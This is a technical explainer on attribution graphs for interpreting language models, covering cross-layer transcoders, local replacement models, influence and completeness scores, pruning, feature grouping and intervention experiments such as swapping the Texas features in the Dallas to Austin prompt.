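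The answer to the greater-than task was partly known, so it could have guided the interpretation. In another test, the researchers tried to work out what randomly chosen features respond to without seeing any text that activated them. One feature received contributions from semicolon features at the current token and, through attention, from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that it detects semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it most supported this guess, as they included such semicolons, for example in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Cases like this show that the edges can be informative, but there are too few of them to tell how often that is true.

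### Cross-layer transcoders

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to appear repeatedly in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. One likely reason is that the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer in many models. Normalisation then scales everything down, so a model has to keep amplifying information for later layers to use it, and each amplification adds another node to the graph.

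A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature do the work of the whole chain. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Writing $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output, the CLT computes

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

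The feature activations $a^\ell$ depend only on layer $\ell$, but the reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ sums the outputs of features from layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers. In a model with 17 MLP layers, a feature in the first layer has 17 decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to, and a feature in the last layer has one.

All layers train together, on the loss

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

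where $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researcher chooses. The second term penalises active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one, so there is little pressure to shrink large activations. The factor $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Without it, the CLT could avoid the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors long.

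Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest ones compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
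| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The fit is clearly worse for the larger model, even with three times as many features and more of them active at once. For both models, larger CLTs had lower errors and, according to automated ratings, features that were easier to interpret.

### The replacement model

A low error at each layer does not guarantee that the features together can reproduce the model's output. One test is to run the model with the CLT's reconstruction in place of every MLP output, while attention is computed as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call this modified model the *replacement model*. With the 10-million-feature CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts.

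This test was fairly demanding because the researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases. Errors also accumulate across layers. The CLT learned from the original model's activations, but each layer of the replacement model receives a stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls these two situations "clean-input" and "error-propagating" evaluation. A reconstruction that exactly replicated each MLP's computation would score about the same on both. A large gap therefore suggests that the dictionary works well only on the activations it was trained on.

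Matching on half of the prompts is not enough to explain individual outputs, because on the other half the replacement model would give a different answer from the one that needs explaining. The graphs therefore use a corrected version of the replacement model.

### The local replacement model

The *local replacement model* is a separate construction for every prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe how to build it, and the steps are the same for per-layer and cross-layer transcoders:

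1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its MLP inputs and outputs, its attention patterns and its normalisation factors.
2. Compute the feature activations from the recorded inputs, and put the transcoder's reconstruction in place of each MLP.
3. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. This difference is a constant vector, the error.
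4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

As in the circuits of Marks and colleagues, adding the errors back makes the resulting model give exactly the same logits as the original on this prompt.

After these steps, the only nonlinear functions left are the activation functions of the features. The local replacement model can be seen as one large neural network that spans all the tokens of the prompt, with features as its neurons. It applies only to this prompt, because the recorded errors and attention patterns would be wrong for any other text.

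### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of this network. It has four types of node:

| Node | One for each | Vector that determines its input | Vector it adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token of the prompt | none | the token's embedding |
| Feature | active feature at a token position | its encoder vector | its activation times its decoder vectors |
| Error | layer and token position | none | true MLP output minus reconstruction |
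| Output | likely next token | the token's unembedding vector minus the average one | none |

For an output node, subtracting the average unembedding vector removes any effect that raises all logits equally, because such an effect doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers usually include only the most likely next tokens as output nodes. Hanna and Ameisen include enough tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

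Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace them further back. Ge and colleagues had also treated SAE errors as "uninterpretable leaf nodes", and removed them before looking for a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues keep them, so a reader can see how much of an explanation is missing. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its origin.

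An edge is the direct effect of one node on another in the local replacement model. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, it is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

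The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target's layer. With per-layer transcoders, only the term for the source's own layer remains. For an embedding or error node, the node's vector replaces the activation and decoder in the formula.

The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that describes how a small change to the stream at one place alters the stream at another. The triangle means the calculation applies a *stop-gradient* to the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, treating them as constants. The derivatives therefore pass only through the residual stream and the value and output matrices of attention heads. If they also passed through the MLPs, the edge would include indirect effects through other features.

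The Jacobian can also be written as a sum over paths:

$$J^{\blacktriangledown} = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i$$

Each step $\pi_i$ takes the path through one layer. It either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. The fixed normalisation factors are further constants. The number of paths grows quickly. With two layers of 12 heads between source and target, there are already 456 paths from one position to a position two tokens later, counting heads that attend to their own position. An edge sums over all these paths, so it gives one feature's total contribution to another without showing which heads carried it.

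### A worked example

Suppose a target feature on the last token of a prompt receives four contributions. The largest comes from a source feature with activation 3 at an earlier token. One head attends to that token with a weight of 0.5, and multiplying the source's decoder by the head's OV matrix and the target's encoder gives 2.

| Source | Route | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at an earlier token | attention head | 3 × 0.5 × 2 | 3 |
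| Feature at the same token | residual stream | 2 × (−0.5) | −1 |
| Embedding of the last token | residual stream | | 0.5 |
| Error node | residual stream | | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | **2.7** |

The total is the target's *preactivation*, the value before its activation function applies. If the JumpReLU threshold is 1, the feature is active with a value of 2.7. Each edge already includes its source's activation, so the edges add up exactly to the preactivation unless the transcoder has biases. With an encoder bias of −1, the preactivation would be 1.7, and no edge would account for the difference.

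Now suppose the target has a weight of 0.4 to the logit of the model's answer. Its edge to that logit is 2.7 × 0.4 = 1.08. The earlier feature affects the logit through the target, but this effect is indirect, so the graph does not show it as an edge from the earlier feature to the logit.

In this example, the target's activation changes linearly only while its preactivation stays above the threshold. Removing the earlier feature would take the preactivation from 2.7 to −0.3, below the threshold, so the activation would fall to 0, a change of 2.7 rather than 3. Removing the negative contribution instead would raise the activation to 3.7. In both cases, the local replacement model keeps the attention weight at 0.5, even if the real model would have attended elsewhere after the change.

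Contributions in real models can cancel much more than this. Ge and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets, using text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". On the first numbers inside the brackets, a feature for the opening bracket contributed 104.1% of the activation. On the "3", which follows the inner closing bracket, it contributed 314.2%. These shares exceed 100% because other contributions are negative, mainly those from a feature for the closing bracket. A list of only the positive contributors would not explain why the feature is much less active on the "3" than the opening brackets alone would make it.

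One can also keep tracing backwards, from each source to its own sources. The tracing ends at embeddings and error nodes, which are the only nodes without incoming edges. Ge and colleagues prove that, in a graph without biases, the activation of any target is the sum of these nodes' contributions through all the active features in between.

### One backward pass per target

Calculating each edge separately from the formula would be slow. Instead, the algorithm takes one target at a time and finds all its incoming edges together:

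1. Place the target's encoder vector, or its unembedding vector if it is an output node, as a gradient at the point where the target reads from the stream.
2. Run one backward pass through the model, with the stop-gradients in place. This carries the vector back along every path at once.
3. At each place where an earlier node writes to the stream, take the dot product of the gradient with the vector that the node adds. For a cross-layer feature, add up the results over the layers it writes to.

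Repeating this for every feature and output node gives the full graph. Its edge values are exact for the local replacement model, whereas the edge scores of Marks and colleagues estimate effects through nonlinear layers.

The number of backward passes grows in proportion to the number of active features. At 88 features per token, a ten-token prompt in the 18-layer model would have roughly 880 feature nodes, so the full graph would take about 900 passes. The graph would also have 170 error nodes, one for each position in each of the 17 layers with an MLP. The number of possible edges grows even faster, since most nodes can connect to every node in later layers at the same or later positions. Ameisen and colleagues report that graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers prune them before reading them.

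For longer prompts, it makes sense to compute only part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues start from the output nodes and keep a queue of the features that seem to influence the output most. They process the most influential feature next and can stop before reaching the rest. Hanna and Ameisen stop after 7,500 features. On the Qwen-3 models, this took from a few seconds with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two with 14 billion.

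### Why matching the output is not enough

The local replacement model's output exactly matches the original model's because the error terms make up any difference, however bad the dictionary is. The match is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones. If the transcoder had no features at all, the error terms would be the complete MLP outputs, and the graph would still have the correct logits but explain nothing.

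Small errors are better evidence, but they are still not proof. In the earlier example, a layer computes the OR of two features, $y = \min(a + b, 1)$. If $a$ and $b$ are always both 1 or both 0 in the training text, a transcoder with a single feature that reads only $a$ would reproduce $y$ perfectly on that text. On a prompt where both are present, the graph would have a strong edge from $a$ and none from $b$. Yet ablating $a$ would leave $y$ at 1 in the real model and reduce it to 0 in the local replacement model.

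Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also risk skipping steps. Suppose a model's first MLP detects Copenhagen, and a later MLP uses the result to produce Denmark. A CLT feature in the first layer could learn to write both outputs. The reconstruction would be accurate at both layers, but the graph would no longer show that the second step depends on the first. Something like this may have happened in the Zagreb example. With per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph did not show this exchange. If the original model also works this way, the CLT's graph is simpler but less accurate.

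Some evidence suggests that different dictionaries can lead to different accounts of the same behaviour. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire used a CLT to re-examine the greater-than task in GPT-2. They recovered meaningful structure but found differences from the mechanism Michael Hanna and colleagues originally described. They suggest that sparse replacements may break a computation down in their own way.

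Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. The only way to find out how quickly the replacement model diverges from the original model is to make the same change in both and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree of agreement under such changes *mechanistic faithfulness*.

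### The cost of training

Building a graph takes little compute once the dictionaries are trained, but training them takes a lot, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) need more than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). For the same number of features, both have the same number of encoder parameters, but a PLT feature has one decoder vector, while a CLT feature has, on average, about half as many as the model has layers.

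Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, has 16 layers and a stream with 2,048 dimensions. With 65,536 features per layer, the encoders have about 2.1 billion parameters for either PLTs or a CLT. The decoders of PLTs have another 2.1 billion, but those of a CLT have about 18.3 billion, which makes the CLT roughly 20 times the size of the model.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip running at half its maximum speed. For Gemma 2 9B and 5 million features, the estimate is 3,844 hours. Splitting the training across chips adds communication overhead, because the chips have to combine their partial reconstructions for all layers.

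Ameisen and colleagues found that at equal training cost, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others, because they need far fewer features in total. This comparison comes from the team that introduced CLTs for circuit tracing, and they add that PLTs can still lead to interesting results. Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs for all their Qwen-3 models, noting that CLTs take more computation to train and more memory to use.

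### Open tools

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library that reduces the computing resources CLTs require. They trained the Llama-3.2-1B dictionary described above in 17 hours on eight H100 chips, using 300 million tokens of web text. To their knowledge, theirs was the first open implementation to train CLTs on a model of that size. Their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

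Much of the saving comes from handling data more efficiently. Compression reduced the recorded activations for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to around 4. The library also exploits sparsity by looking up only the decoder vectors of active features, since inactive features add nothing to the reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested this kind of optimisation but had not built it.

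CLT-Forge computes its graphs with another library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Given a model and a set of already trained transcoders of either kind, circuit-tracer builds the attribution graph, prunes it, displays it for labelling and lets users change feature activations to test their interpretation. Because the transcoders are often much larger than the model, it keeps their decoders on disk until it needs them. Hanna and colleagues report that this made graphs possible for models of 14 billion parameters, up from 2 billion in earlier open work.

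Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the library public. People can use it without writing code through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The site also hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

Which models can be studied depends mostly on which dictionaries someone has trained. The package page, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, lists these:

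| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2-1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | no |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes | no |
| GPT-OSS 20B | no | yes |

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that circuit-tracer now also accepts per-layer transcoders with the TopK activation rule, including a set trained at Meta. They describe a new kind of graph from the research group OpenMOSS for Qwen3-1.7B, with nodes for attention as well as for MLP features.

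## Reducing the graph to an explanation

Most edges in an attribution graph hardly affect the output. Researchers reduce the graph in two stages. First, a program uses a formula to rank the nodes by their effect on the output and removes the weak ones. Then people, or increasingly other language models, label the remaining features and use judgement to group them by role.

### Influence

Many features have little direct effect on the output and act mainly through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by *influence*, which counts every path from a node to the output:

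1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. Multiply the values along each path, and add up the results for all paths between two nodes.

Matrix powers carry out the third step. The entries of $A$ are the strengths of paths with one edge, those of $A^2$ cover paths with two edges, and so on. The total is

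$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The sum has finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the model. A node's influence is its entry in the output node's row of $B$. If the graph has several output nodes, the calculation averages their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

Suppose a logit receives 3 from feature $f_1$ and −1 from feature $f_2$. All of $f_1$'s input comes from an embedding, while $f_2$ receives equal amounts from the embedding and an error node. After the first two steps, the logit's incoming edges have weights 0.75 and 0.25.

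| Node | Calculation | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | 1 / 4 | 0.25 |
| Embedding | 1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Error node | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.125 |

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit passes through it, with each step chosen in proportion to the normalised edges. Every walk ends at an embedding or an error node, so the influences of those nodes add up to 1.

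On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the logit did, and that both were better predictors than the feature's activation.

However, influence doesn't show whether a node raises or lowers the logit. In the example, $f_2$ lowers it, so removing $f_2$ would raise the logit from 2 to 3. If both inputs to $f_2$ are positive, the embedding contributes 3 through $f_1$ and −0.5 through $f_2$, for a total of 2.5, and the error node contributes −0.5. The embedding's influence is 0.875 because influence ignores sign, which makes the embedding's share 3.5 out of 4.

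One reason to drop the signs is that a token with strong effects on the output in both directions could have a signed total near zero, and a ranking by that total would discard it. Ameisen and colleagues mention another option, setting negative edges to zero, but this would give $f_2$ no influence. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) keeps the signs when it traces credit back to the input, so a token's score is positive if it pushed the target up and negative if it pushed the target down.

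### Replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes also have influence, and two scores measure how much of the graph they account for. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that starts at embeddings rather than at error nodes:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} I}{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} I + \sum_{\text{errors}} I}$$

Here $I$ is a node's influence. The score is the chance that the backward walk reaches the prompt without hitting an error node. In the example, the score is 0.875.

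The *completeness score* looks at each node's inputs separately. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies both scores to graphs of whole conversations, defines it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings, weighted by the node's influence:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The sum runs over features and output nodes, and $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s normalised input that comes from error nodes. A single output node counts with a weight of 1. In the example, the logit and $f_1$ have no error input, and half of $f_2$'s input is error, so the score is

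$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.75 + 0.25} = 0.9375$$

The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit. A path from the error node through $f_2$ to the logit adds nothing to the replacement score, but completeness still counts the step from $f_2$ to the logit as explained.

The difference between the scores helps explain why cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) do better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Ameisen and colleagues give two example prompts for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each kind of dictionary:

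| Example prompt and measure | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy about capital cities, average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Prompt completed with "telephone", completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Prompt completed with "telephone", replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Path length is the number of edges from an embedding to the logit, averaged over paths, with stronger paths weighted more heavily. The completeness scores are almost equal, so both dictionaries explain a typical step about equally well. But errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input at every node comes from features or embeddings, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. So the PLT's longer paths could account for most of its lower replacement score.

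*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a collection of replications introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, also reports that CLTs generally beat PLTs on replacement score, even with the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic. In one experiment on GPT-2, the researchers further trained a set of transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two models fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A high replacement score therefore does not guarantee that the features alone would reproduce the output well.

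### Pruning

Pruning at the usual thresholds, which Hanna and Ameisen also use, keeps the smallest set of nodes that together have 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised value by the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges that make up 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

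In the example above, the four influences add up to 2, and the embedding and $f_1$ account for 1.625 of that, or 81%. An 80% threshold would keep those two and remove $f_2$, so a reader would see only the path that raises the logit.

To score a pruned graph fairly, researchers count whatever they removed as error. In the replications, Lindsey and colleagues describe adding each removed feature's contributions to the error node at the same layer and position. If $f_2$'s contribution of −1 moves to an error node, the example's replacement score falls from 0.875 to 0.75 and its completeness from 0.94 to 0.86. This procedure adds the contributions before taking absolute values, so two removed features with opposite effects can cancel and make the missing part look smaller than it is.

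Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on a prompt with another fictional acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses little, but each later cut loses more. A person can take in a graph of 27 nodes at a glance, but it leaves over 40% of the weighted input to its nodes unexplained.

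The same threshold can keep very different numbers of nodes on different prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for a diffusion model with separate streams for images and text. The graphs for text features started out smaller than those for image features but were larger after pruning, because influence in the text graphs was spread more evenly, so it took more nodes to reach the 80% threshold.

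In the replications, the best graphs of a given final size came from dictionaries with about five to ten times as many active features as the researchers wanted to keep, followed by pruning. Training a dictionary with fewer active features would avoid some of this pruning, but the results suggest that too few would make the final graph worse.

### From the graph to "DAG"

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To read it, researchers label the features one by one in an interactive display. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words and those in late layers tend to promote particular tokens, but the features in between are harder to label.

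On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them into one *supernode*, a group of features that they treat as a unit.

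Grouping the rest of the graph in the same way gives the familiar chain from the words to their initials, in groups such as "say D_" and "say _A", and then to "say DAG". It also shows an intermediate group, "say DA_". Attention heads carry the information from the words to the end of the prompt, where later MLP layers amplify it. Each group also has a direct edge to the logit, which covers paths that pass through attention but no further MLP.

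The edge from one group to another is a weighted average over the features in the target group. Each target feature contributes the sum of its normalised edges from all features in the source group. Features that receive more of their input from outside the target group get more weight, because features within a group often activate each other.

The researchers tested this account in the original model by setting every feature in a group to the negative of its value while holding attention fixed. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for saying its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicts.

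Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" in this way barely changed the logit of "DAG". The researchers saw an effect from "say _A" only when they set it to −5 times its original value. They point out that "say _A" contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" acts on the logit through "say DA_". This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the effect of suppressing a group depends on how many features someone happened to put in it.

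### Why grouping is subjective

Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping of features "inherently somewhat subjective". They group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show. They prefer groups whose members promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed.

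Some choices about how to group features are debatable. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one of the features in the Michael Jordan group is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The researchers included it because the name is what matters in this prompt. This is reasonable, but someone who already expects a certain mechanism could use the same reasoning to fit almost any feature into it.

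Labels can also be wrong when features have a precise meaning. In the model's addition circuits, the researchers could check each feature against every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found that they had made many mistakes when relying on example texts alone. For instance, they had labeled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such errors to be worse in areas where they can't check every case, such as refusals.

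Finally, the published diagrams leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as one for "this is a math problem", so they chose not to compute how much of the output these diagrams explain. The scores in the pruning table apply to graphs before this manual selection.

### Automated groups and labels

Annotating one graph by hand can take an expert an hour or two. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model instead, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. The annotating model first describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups.

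Patel and colleagues compared the automated groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B. They gave another model a description of a group and asked it to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. The model succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automated groups of similar size. When it had to identify texts that activate the features, it scored about 82% for both. The second result seems more informative. The first test used the feature descriptions, which gave the automated method an advantage because it had grouped features by the similarity of those descriptions.

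The method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position. On questions about capital cities, it found a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts, but on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

*Probe prompting* groups features by how they behave on new text. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) have a language model write four or five variations on the original prompt. They record the words on which each feature peaks, then use fixed rules to assign the feature a role and a name. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature peaks on "is", so it might detect that word. On the variations it also peaks on "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)".

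For this prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting graph has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made graph with 21 features in five groups scores 0.70 and 0.30, respectively. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of features, since both scores count everything outside the selection as error and neither depends on how the selected features are grouped.

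An intervention compares the automated and human groups more fairly. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state and amplified those for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did so for 40 states with the automated Texas groups and for 38 with the human ones, so the hundreds of extra features made almost no difference. Both times, the groups for the other 49 states came from the automated method, because nobody had annotated those graphs by hand.

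Choosing features by influence alone worked for at most 6 of the 49 states, even though the chosen features had more total influence than the automated groups. The labels add information because a feature's influence shows how much it matters to the output, but not which concept it represents. The method is less reliable outside geography. Swaps between states worked for 73% of all pairs, but swaps between paintings, where the model had to name the painter, worked for 19%.

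Arora and colleagues go further with ADAG, a system that turns the graph into a written description. It uses the model's own MLP neurons instead of a trained dictionary. For each neuron, it calculates how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions have a similarity of zero, which helps keep excitatory and inhibitory neurons in separate groups.

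ADAG scores a description by how well another language model can use it to predict these contributions. On eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues compared its descriptions with those of a human expert. The figures are average correlations between predicted and actual contributions:

| What the description covers | Human expert | ADAG |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from input tokens | 0.78 | 0.77 |
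| Contributions to output tokens | 0.65 | 0.81 |

ADAG's scores are for the best of 20 attempts at each description, chosen by that same score, so they are somewhat inflated. Still, some of the groups it found automatically had effects that matched their labels. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ablating the group "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead of "Austin".

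Arora and colleagues also used the system to study a prompt that gets the same model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Ablating a group of 13 neurons that ADAG had labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of answers with harmful advice from 28% to 88%, but also made about a fifth of the answers incoherent. Ablating another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", reduced harmful advice to zero. However, the researchers think this group handles following instructions in general, which its label does not suggest. People still have to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals example and 20 for the pills example.

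### When error nodes dominate

All these methods rely on features. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes. The researchers who ran the replications report that these nodes often prevent them from tracing the circuits they care about.

The scrambled request for malware, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, is an extreme case. The graph contains recognisable features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, but the researchers cannot trace them back through the error nodes on scrambled words such as "TAhT SEaRChEs". They think the dictionary reconstructs the model's activity poorly on these words because the text is so unlike its usual input.

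Such a gap would lower the scores by different amounts. Suppose the logit receives all its input from refusal features, and 90% of their input comes from error nodes. Completeness would still be 0.55, because the last step is fully explained, while the replacement score would be 0.1. Pruning would not help, because the error nodes have most of the influence and would be among the last nodes removed.

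## Showing that a model took an intermediate step

Researchers most often use attribution graphs to argue that, on a particular prompt, a model first represented X and then used X to produce Y. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, it may first represent Texas. It may also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the answer would be the same. The claim that it used Texas requires four things:

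- X is active on the prompt.
- The input causes X, so suppressing the relevant part of the input weakens X.
- X acts on Y.
- Replacing X with an alternative changes Y as predicted, for example from Austin to Sacramento.

A graph can show that the representation of an intermediate step is active and suggest what activates it and what it affects. But the graph's edges describe the local replacement model, so researchers have to test them in the original model. Replacing the representation with that of a different step is a more demanding test than removing it, because many kinds of damage can make a model lose the right answer, but few would make it give one particular wrong answer.

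### Decoding a concept is not enough

A weaker claim is that X can be decoded from the model's activations, usually with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on them. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

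Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built two attribution graphs for each prompt. One traces the logit of the next token, and the other a probe's score for a concept such as toxicity. A neutral report that quotes a toxic remark, for instance, can score high on toxicity even if the model continues it harmlessly. They then ablated the features that appeared in only one graph. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating those found only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Ablating those found only in the logit graph changed the next token on every prompt but lowered the score only to 101.8.

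The separation is not always this clean. For truthfulness, ablating the features found only in the probe's graph changed the next token on 25% of prompts. Ablating the features shared by the toxicity and logit graphs changed it on 38%. Some of what a probe detects does affect the output, but the probe's score alone does not measure how much.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" with a probability of 98%. In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. Both groups raise the logit of "Austin", directly and through a "say Austin" group.

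The Texas group consists of features for narrower topics, such as Texas law and government, and the researchers judged that together they represent the state. They settled on the groups before measuring any intervention's effects, which makes it harder to fit the groups to the results.

Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the Texas and "say Austin" features to zero but left the "say a capital" features at 88% of their original value. The model then named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). This result is expected if "Dallas" determines the state and "capital" determines the kind of answer.

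For the swap experiments, the researchers built graphs for similar prompts about other cities and found the features that took the place of the Texas group. They then activated these features on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues report these results:

| City in the other prompt | Inserted features | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
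| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

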